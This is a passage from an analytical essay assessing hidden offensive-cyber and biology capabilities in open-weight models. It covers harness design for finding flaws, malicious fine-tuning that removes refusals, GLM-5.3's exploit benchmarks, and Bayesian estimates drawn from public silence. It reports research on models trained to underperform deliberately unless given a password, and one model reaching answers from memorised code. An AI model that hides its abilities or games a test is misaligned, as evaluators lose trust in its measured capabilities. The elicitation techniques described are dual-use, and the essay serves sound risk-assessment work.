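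Chain-of-thought prompting required no money or special skill. As Raymond would have predicted, members of the public found it early. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did arithmetic better when a character talked through it. But few people saw what this meant, and a recognised demonstration took another year and a half. The method also did nothing for small models, so a tester who tried it on one would probably have dismissed it.

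Developers now train models to reason step by step without being asked, which has closed this gap. The large gaps in 2026 come from harnesses and further training.

### The same model in a better harness

Two of the flaws that Anthropic credited to Claude Mythos Preview have become a test for weaker models: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing code that gives a stranger complete control of a server. Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, the company that found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026) that small, cheap models, most of them open, could recognise much of what Mythos had found. He gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function in a single request, with no tools, and all eight spotted the flaw. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler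 because it depends on a number growing too large and wrapping around to a negative value. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole chain, though Kimi K2 came close.

The obvious objection is that Fort did the hardest part by showing the models where to look. His OpenBSD prompt also told them to consider wraparound. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, adds that the models only had to describe how an attack might work, not build one, and that AISLE sells a competing product. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the same models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

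The security company Semgrep tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file and asked them to find a vulnerability, eight times each. Three were leading closed models, and Semgrep counted the other two as open. None fully explained either flaw. They did better when Semgrep narrowed the request to the faulty function, but were still unreliable.

Fort's finding that all eight models detected the FreeBSD vulnerability also became weaker evidence when the models were tested on the repaired code, as a reader had suggested. Three of them, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, reported a vulnerability in all three runs on the repaired code, just as they had on the faulty code, so their reports are no evidence of a flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

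AISLE then built a simple scanner that needs no hints, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For each file, the model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside input enters it. In a second request, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews its findings sceptically over several rounds, and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner doesn't run any code or plan its own investigation. All six models tested on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file found the flaw at least once in three runs, and 13 of the 18 runs succeeded. With the same weights as before, gpt-oss-20b raised no false alarms on the repaired code, where it had previously raised one every time.

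Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the effect of a harness just as clearly. In Semgrep's whole-file test, it missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that the same model found the flaw in a more structured workflow, for less than $30 a file. By the calculation behind the rule of three, eight misses rule out a success rate above 31% with 95% confidence, but only for Semgrep's prompt.

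| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty function, with context or hints (Fort) | All eight models found it | One of eight explained it fully |
| The faulty function, with a plain request (Semgrep) | The three closed models named the right function every time | No model explained it fully more than twice in eight tries |
| The whole file, with a plain request (Semgrep) | No model explained it fully | No model explained it fully |
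| The whole file, in AISLE's scanner (Fort) | All six models found it at least once in three runs | No result reported |
| A structured workflow (Vidoc Security) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced it | Only Opus 4.6 reproduced it |

Finding a known flaw again is easier than finding a new one, because the people writing the prompts know what kind of flaw to expect. AISLE therefore ran its scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. The scanner produced hundreds of candidates. AISLE reviewed the best 30 to 40 and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. These finds came from GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model. But when AISLE switched to open models and gave the scanner the file containing the memory error, gpt-oss-120b found it in all four runs and gpt-oss-20b in all three. Both models had been public since August 2025, so anyone who had written a similar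 program of about 1,700 lines could have used them to find the error.

*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes a search in which an open model found a previously unknown flaw from start to finish. In Niels Provos's harness, one agent directs others through a written journal, and each hypothesis must pass a test that runs the code. When Provos replaced a Claude model with Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and changed nothing else, the harness found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, though he used a stronger closed model to judge how serious it was. Runs with GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, nearly three times the estimate given earlier for an average agentic conversation on OpenRouter, and cost roughly $30. A smaller open model could not operate the harness, so the method still requires a sufficiently capable model.

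Most of these testers have a commercial interest in their results. AISLE and Semgrep sell security systems built around other companies' models, so they gain if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. But Provos, who gives his harness away, reached much the same conclusion, as did the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo reports that open models trailed Claude Opus on harder targets and that a good harness closed most of the difference. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Because it shares a base model with GLM-5, Iozzo attributes its lead over other open models mainly to post-training.

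### What OpenAI got out of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the worst that someone with a copy could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary with expert knowledge, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

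They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It lost little general ability. They then trained it separately in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mixture of expert questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 "capture the flag" practice challenges, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

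Fine-tuning raised the biology scores considerably. The released model had scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise scored lower. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but OpenAI hadn't given the others the same training, so the comparison understates what they could do.

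Training gpt-oss for hacking hardly helped. On professional-level challenges the improvement was within the margin of error, and no version of the model beat o3 on any hacking test. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples from another model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps, but none of their alternatives added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising, but they estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be acceptable for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

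A leading laboratory applied its most effective training methods to one of its own models, and the model's hacking ability barely changed. This is good evidence that the elicitation gap can be small. If every open model responded this way, assessors could worry much less about what future fine-tuning might bring out.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A year later, Zhipu got a very different result from further training. Its model card for *GLM-5.3* states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Some of the scores Zhipu reported are below.

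| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws, over 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards full exploits in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Tasks solved out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Tasks solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | General tasks at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

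ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a score of 54.4% doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 completed more than half of the exploits. The company ran most of these tests itself, and the card gives the settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so a better harness may account for part of the increase. A high CyberGym score also doesn't show that a model can find many new vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the CyberGym paper reports 759 crashes, of which nine were confirmed new vulnerabilities.

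The public quickly noticed that GLM-5.2 could find security flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, dates its release to 13 June. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 25 June two security companies had found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Its gain in building exploits was a larger surprise, and became known only when Zhipu announced it two months after the release.

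Zhipu writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu may therefore have expected the practice to improve the model's hacking, but not so quickly.

The contrast with gpt-oss probably comes from the breadth of the training. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, and training on 264 exercises did not fix these problems. Zhipu trained its model on a much wider range of work, including tasks that resembled "real units of expert work", according to its launch post, as quoted by Constellation Research. GLM-5.3's score on general command-line tasks rose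 about sixfold. Developing an exploit takes hours of debugging, so a model that gets better at long tasks in general should also get better at developing exploits. OpenAI's result therefore bounds what an adversary could gain from a few hundred hacking exercises, but not what a company could gain from a full post-training programme.

Very few users could attempt such a programme. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions. The model card doesn't say what Zhipu's training cost. If it cost many millions of dollars, most of the gain was not an undiscovered capability of GLM-5.2, although a state could still have paid for the training.

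### Revealing an ability or creating one

A defender of the argument from public use could reply that Zhipu created a new ability, so the public had nothing to find in GLM-5.2. Researchers have disputed for some time whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model more likely to use those it already has.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded (pass@k). The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. Lucky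 guesses don't explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest questions it had answered in another test, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training made models succeed more often on problems the base model could already solve, but made some other problems harder to solve.

They found an exception in distillation, where a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The small model then solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. They also left open whether training in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again could add new abilities. Hacking practice is this kind of training, so their main result may not apply to GLM-5.3. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this result even for reasoning problems, arguing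 that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training is suitably ordered.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got similar gains without any training. A language model assigns a probability p to every possible answer. They drew answers in proportion to p^α, with α = 4 in their illustration, which makes probable answers much more likely and improbable ones rarer. This differs from the common practice of favoring probable words at each step. Suppose a model opens with word A 40% of the time and word B 60% of the time. A leads to one answer, while B leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the model would usually choose B. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so it would usually choose A, which leads to the most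 probable answer.

No one can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this distribution by repeatedly revising text. It generates some text, picks a random point in it and regenerates everything after that point. It then keeps the new version or returns to the old one, depending on the probability the model assigns to each as a whole. After many such steps, the base models nearly matched, on mathematics problems, versions trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them at programming. These steps made the method slow, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by revising mainly where the model's predictions are least certain. The time needed to bring out an ability can thus fall substantially in eight months while the weights stay the same.

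In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found no consistent improvement when they tried the method on harder problems. They used 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, where reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two would have picked different next words. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

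Few people would think of that opening word unless they had already seen the trained model use it. An ability can depend on a few choices that nobody happens to make. But the untrained model could not make the other choices alone, and someone had to do the training to learn what they were. Such an ability is "already there" in a sense, but not easy to reach.

Researchers have also hidden abilities on purpose to see which methods recover them. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and sometimes restored other hidden abilities too. In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover. On a programming task, prompting failed and only fine-tuning worked. In a later exercise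 at the UK's AI Security Institute, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of models that were deliberately underperforming. It sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so improvement alone didn't show that a model had been hiding an ability.

The effort needed to reach an ability matters more to an assessor than what the training's effect is called. Suppose a model builds a certain exploit once in 200 attempts, and post-training raises this to one in two. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts and check each by machine has a 99% chance of success even without the training, so for them the ability was present at release. Someone who can make only ten attempts in a laboratory has a 5% chance without the training and a 99.9% chance with it, so for practical purposes the training gave them the ability.

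### Knowledge that the model never learned

Some abilities are harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models did as well as others on unrelated tests. They were also substantially resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, which used up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Casper reports that defences added after the main training fail within a couple of hundred steps.

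OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, cutting several datasets by about half, but this had no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. To learn a widely repeated fact, a model probably needs only a fraction of the texts that contain it, so a filter has to remove nearly all of them to work.

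O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a search tool can supply it automatically. The experiment used small models, and a better-funded adversary could train for longer than 10,000 steps. Filtering is also unlikely to work for hacking, because a model learns most of what it needs from ordinary programming. Still, if a developer documents thorough filtering, an assessor has good reason to assign a lower prior to dangerous biology capabilities and to expect a future fine-tune to produce less of them.

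### What a directed test leaves out

Most directed tests come from one team with a deadline, which lacks the public's time, numbers and variety. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much such a team can leave out. Before releasing a 32-billion-parameter programming model in September 2025, Meta tested it for hacking and for chemical and biological risks. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. In the hacking exercises, the model had two basic tools and ten attempts of 15 minutes each. Neither it nor the three open models tested alongside it compromised any of the ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release would add no risk beyond that of existing open models.

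Meta says that successful attempts usually finished well within 15 minutes and that more time added almost nothing. That may be right for these models and tasks, but more time did help on ExploitGym, where extending the limit from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total from 105 to 130 and Kimi K3's from 36 to 70. Meta also saw models describe the steps of an attack without carrying them out, and suggested safety training as the cause. People who download a model can remove that training, so the test should have removed it too. Meta lists the simple tools as a limitation and says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future tests.

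OpenAI's test was far more thorough but still had gaps. Its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its harness was basic, as Wallace and colleagues say. Eight months after the release, gpt-oss-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw in a single answer in Fort's tests. The published test hadn't measured this useful skill, which became easy to exploit at scale only once somebody wrote a suitable scanner. Fort's result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model was bad at attacking whole networks, since recognising a flaw is a much smaller task.

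Relying on one team is risky for the same reason as relying on one harness. Vidoc Security found the OpenBSD flaw using Opus 4.6 and a modest budget, but anyone who had read only Semgrep's whole-file results would have concluded that the model could not find it.

### Putting a number on u

These cases cannot show how common hidden ability is. People seldom write about harnesses that find nothing, so published examples, such as the harness that found a 27-year-old flaw, make hidden ability look more common than it is. The cases do show that shared failures happen in practice and that better prompts, harnesses and training can each remove one. The gpt-oss and *Deep Ignorance* results show that considerable effort can also find little.

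The ranges below are judgements about hacking tasks only, for a popular open model about six months after release. The last column shows how far silence could lower a 20% prior even if λ were very large.

| Level of elicitation | Main grounds | u | Lowest value a 20% prior can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Chain-of-thought took 20 months to become known, but models now reason by default | 0.05–0.1 | 1.2–2.4% |
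| A good harness | Unchanged models went from failure to success in a better workflow | 0.2–0.4 | 4.8–9.1% |
| Extensive post-training | GLM-5.3's exploit score more than doubled GLM-5.2's, while gpt-oss hardly improved; few users can attempt it | 0.6–0.9 | 13–18% |

In biology, where experts have good reason not to publish, u should be higher at every level. Thorough data filtering lowers the prior, not u.

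A directed test reduces u only to the extent that it avoids the causes that kept the public from finding or reporting the capability. Suppose that u is 0.3 and consists of three separate possibilities: a 15% chance that nobody's harness is good enough, a 10% chance that nobody has done the necessary training, and a 5% chance that everyone who succeeds keeps quiet. A developer fine-tunes the model with great skill but uses an ordinary harness, and finds nothing. If the test would have caught 90% of the cases due to training or secrecy but none of those due to the harness, u falls to 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.165. With λ very large, the probability that the model has the capability then falls from 7.0% to 4.0%. If the developer had also used a much better harness, so that the test would have caught 90% of all three kinds of case, finding nothing would have lowered the probability to 0.7%.

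## A full assessment of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 suits a full assessment because its weights have been publicly downloadable since late August 2026 and several outside organisations have tested how well it hacks. It also prompted Lambert to argue in October, from a lack of visible harm, that releasing such a model is not very dangerous, though he partly reconsidered within the month.

### From the announcement to December

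Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. By Zhipu's own figures, the model was good at building exploits but clearly behind Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that in a separate timed test, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Zhipu held the weights back for about two weeks of safety tests and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. After that, Zhipu could enforce the restriction only on its own service.

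On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date. It put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%), while Claude Mythos Preview built 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from six percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to three in GLM-5.3's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants mandatory testing of open models, so it has some interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but CAISI had reached a similar view. Testers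 also found that the model's safeguards were weak, which matters little for anyone who has the weights and can remove the safeguards.

Lambert published his argument on 6 October, just under six weeks after the weights became public. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had caused alarm about Mythos in April, but saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing risks rather than created a new kind.

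The disclosures about PHP and GitLab followed about two weeks later. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand on 25 October, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He added that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works.

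By 5 December, no investigator had publicly and reliably traced an attack to GLM-5.3. Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but that was before anyone could download the model. In late October, hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mentions this theft, and the FBI blamed it on North Korea, but no public evidence connects it with GLM-5.3.

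### Three tests from late October

The research group Epoch AI tried the most realistic attack. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, so for a while anyone can study a fix and attack people who don't have it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used this gap to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, with about $1,000 of computing.

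KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model received a Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. After being told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, it chose the flaws and planned the attack without help. It succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 could therefore already attack the current version of Firefox when Lambert wrote his article of 6 October, though nobody had yet said so publicly.

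The six successes are not fully independent. Linux.org.ru's *GLM-5.3* explains that each attack relied on the same previously unpublished flaw in the browser's sandbox. The model rediscovered it every time, in 12 to 48 hours of work. Mozilla closed the flaw on 27 October. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, without success.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, each with several stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment.

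Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory helped it in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Memory would help much less with a flaw that was already in the original, so tests of this kind probably overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. Epoch's experiment largely avoids this problem, because Mozilla's repairs were too recent for the model to have learned many of them in training.

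The third test, by Japan's AI Safety Institute, nearly went badly wrong. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the test in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute had reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then gave GLM-5.3 the same test, ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

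The institute's staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three harness settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is passed back to it at each step, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22. It reached the highest level on eight tasks, and in seven of those it could run code of its own choosing. Running all 41 tasks cost about $680.

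| Tester and conditions | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, three runs per task combined for GLM-5.3 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, best of three runs per task for GLM-5.3 | 21.4% | about 61% |
| Japan's institute, first harness | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected harness | 21.0% | 52.1% |

The figures are shares of the full ExploitBench score. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the details of Zhipu's runs come from its model card for *GLM-5.3*. Three testers with working harnesses got fairly similar scores, given that they counted repeated runs differently. The faulty harness lowered GLM-5.2's score by only a sixth but GLM-5.3's by more than nine tenths. A harness that was adequate for one model can therefore hide almost everything its successor can do, even when both models have the same base.

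ExploitBench doesn't test a complete attack on a browser, because it runs V8 without the sandbox that surrounds it in Chrome. The flaws were also already known, so the model's training data may have described some of them. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks it.

### What older closed models predicted

Before any of these results, an assessor could have estimated GLM-5.3's abilities from the usual delay between closed and open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that delay for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around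 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Open models therefore trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated them, because it made no special effort to get each one's best performance. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a company's defended network.

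Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should have matched it between August and November, and GLM-5.3 arrived in August. The match was not certain beforehand. The institute cautioned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so even odds would have been a reasonable prior. Later estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are consistent with the range. CAISI estimated four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven.

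These comparisons say nothing about biology. The UK institute states that nobody should draw inferences from its hacking results to other capabilities.

### No major public harm

The first claim to assess is that the absence of public reports makes serious harm from GLM-5.3 unlikely. No observation could count against "serious harm" without a specified rate, so suppose that people using the model cause about one major attack a month, where "major" means that the attack disrupts an essential service or costs at least $100 million. This hypothesis assumes whatever level of elicitation attackers actually use.

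Nobody reliably traced such an attack to GLM-5.3 between about 28 August and 5 December, or roughly 3.25 months. λ is the expected number of attacks multiplied by the chance that investigators trace a given attack to the model and say so publicly. That chance is low because exploits are hard to trace to a model. If it is 10%, 25% or 50%, λ is about 0.3, 0.8 or 1.6, respectively.

The shared failure here would be that investigators can't attribute any attack to privately run weights, however many there are. A value of 0.3 for u seems reasonable, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Starting from a prior of 20%, the middle values give

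0.25 × [0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−0.8)] = 0.154,

or a probability of 13.3%. On 6 October λ would have been only about 0.3, and the same calculation would have given 17%. Lambert's evidence did bear on this claim, but six weeks of it was worth about three percentage points.

It was stronger evidence against the prediction he was mainly answering. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". If a disaster means crippled infrastructure, everyone would notice it even without knowing which model was used, so u might be only 0.05. A prediction of one such event a month gives λ = 1.3 by 6 October, and a 20% prior falls to 7%. By 5 December it falls to about 2% if we don't count the October disclosures, which caused serious problems for PHP's developers and website owners but didn't shut down hospitals or power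 grids.

Lambert's own forecast, an acceleration in ordinary incidents, is much harder to check. If there are normally four major attacks a month and the model adds one, we would expect about 16 attacks in 3.25 months instead of 13. Chance alone moves such totals up or down by about four, so nobody could detect the difference yet. We also can't judge the forecast from October's rise in reported vulnerabilities, because defenders with closed models found many of the flaws.

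Directed tests also provide little direct evidence about harm. Lambert points out that Epoch's Firefox attack works only if a victim visits the attacker's page, and that finding an exploit is one of several steps. The tests do remove one reason to expect no harm, namely that attackers might lack the technical means.

The result is about 13% for one major attack a month, and it ranges from 7% to 18% across the inputs above. The estimate should expire at the end of February 2027, when the assessor would have another three months of observation, or earlier if someone credibly attributes an attack to the model.

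### No exploit-building ability

The second claim is that GLM-5.3 can't build a working exploit for a known flaw in a browser engine, even with a good harness, without further training. Public silence never supported this claim, because Zhipu announced the ability before releasing the weights. But we can still ask how much evidence silence would have provided if Zhipu had published no scores and nobody had tested the model for a month.

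GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads in a month. At the earlier guess of one team per fifty downloads, about 8,200 teams had their own copy. If 2% of them tried to build exploits and 10% of those were qualified, there were about 16 qualified teams. If each had a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of publishing a success within the month, λ is about 2. With less favourable guesses (1% try, 10% of those are qualified, 50% succeed and 10% publish), λ is about 0.4. With more favourable ones (5% try, 20% of those are qualified, 70% succeed and 50% publish), λ is about 29. The range is wide because small changes in each factor multiply.

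The previous section put u between 0.2 and 0.4 for a good harness. Starting from even odds, the middle values λ = 2 and u = 0.3 would have lowered the probability to 28%. Averaging the chance of silence over three equally likely values of λ would have lowered it to 33% instead.

An assessor who stopped there would have put the odds at about two to one that the model lacked the ability, when in fact the model had it. An estimate that uncertain can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, but it would have been a poor basis for telling Mozilla that it needn't hurry. Running ExploitBench would have cost a few hundred dollars and settled the question in a few days.

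Directed tests then refuted the claim. GLM-5.3 built working exploits and independent testers repeated the result, so it doesn't matter how many users failed or never tried. The finding will remain true because published weights keep their abilities.

The wider claim that GLM-5.3 can't attack Chrome as it attacked Firefox is still unsettled, and the evidence for it will soon be out of date. If each failed attempt on Chrome cost the same $1,000 as a success on Firefox, Epoch's $100,000 paid for about 100 attempts. The rule of three would then put the success rate below 3%, but only with Epoch's tools and instructions. That limit seems unlikely to hold for more than three months, and a markedly better harness should make it obsolete sooner.

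### No serious biological help

The third claim is that GLM-5.3 gives no serious biological help. The dangerous capability would be helping a person with some laboratory training produce a dangerous pathogen that they couldn't have produced with the internet and textbooks alone. The level is the released model with refusals removed and a search tool attached.

At the download rate above, about 25,000 teams would have had a copy over three months. With the fractions used earlier for biology, the expected number of qualified attempts is 0.125. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, each success has a 30% chance of being recognised, and each recognised success has a 10% chance of becoming public, then λ is about 0.001.

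Secrecy also makes u high, but λ is so close to zero that even a u of zero would barely change the probability. A 20% prior stays at 20%. If there were ten times as many qualified people, and they succeeded and published far more often than seems likely, λ might reach 0.1, and with u at 0.5 the probability would fall to 19.2%.

Published tests don't fill the gap. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but that part of the report didn't measure whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 also got 91.4% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but that doesn't show that it could help somebody through a failed experiment. None of the outside tests of GLM-5.3 described above covers biology.

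The result should be the same as the prior, whether that was 5% or 50%. An expiry date would be misleading here, because it would suggest that the three months of silence had established something.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Least informative inputs | Middle inputs | Most informative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model causes one major attack a month | 20% | λ = 0.3, u = 0.5: 17.9% | λ = 0.8, u = 0.3: 13.3% | λ = 1.6, u = 0.1: 6.6% |
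| It can build browser exploits (one month of supposed silence) | 50% | λ = 0.4, u = 0.4: 44.5% | λ = 2, u = 0.3: 28.3% | λ = 29, u = 0.2: 16.7% |
| It gives serious biological help | 20% | λ = 0.0001, u = 0.9: 20.0% | λ = 0.001, u = 0.7: 20.0% | λ = 0.1, u = 0.5: 19.2% |

The next table adds the directed tests.

| Claim | What directed tests add | Result on 5 December 2026 | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
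| No major public harm | Attackers have the means; nothing on whether they use them | Harm at one major attack a month is unlikely (about 13%); a smaller rise would be invisible | End of February 2027, or the first credible attribution |
| No exploit-building ability | Several independent teams built working exploits | False | Never; only limits on harder targets, such as Chrome, expire |
| No serious biological help | Nothing on whether the model's help is accurate or useful | Unknown; the prior stands | When a competent team tests it |

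### Two arguments that can fail together

When directed tests find nothing, as with Chrome, an assessor will want to combine that evidence with public silence. Engineers who certify safety-critical software also combine evidence. They often support a claim with two different arguments, called legs, such as a long run of tests without failure and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. In 2003 Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined how much confidence the second leg adds, which depends on whether the doubts about the two legs are related. If the specification is wrong, for instance, the proof may be valid and the tests may all pass, because both check the program against that specification.

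For a model, the quantity we need is the chance that both legs miss a capability that exists:

P(both miss) = P(public silence | capability) × P(test finds nothing | capability and public silence).

The second factor may be higher than the test's ordinary miss rate. If the capability exists and the public has failed to show it, something may be making it hard to find, possibly for the testers as well.

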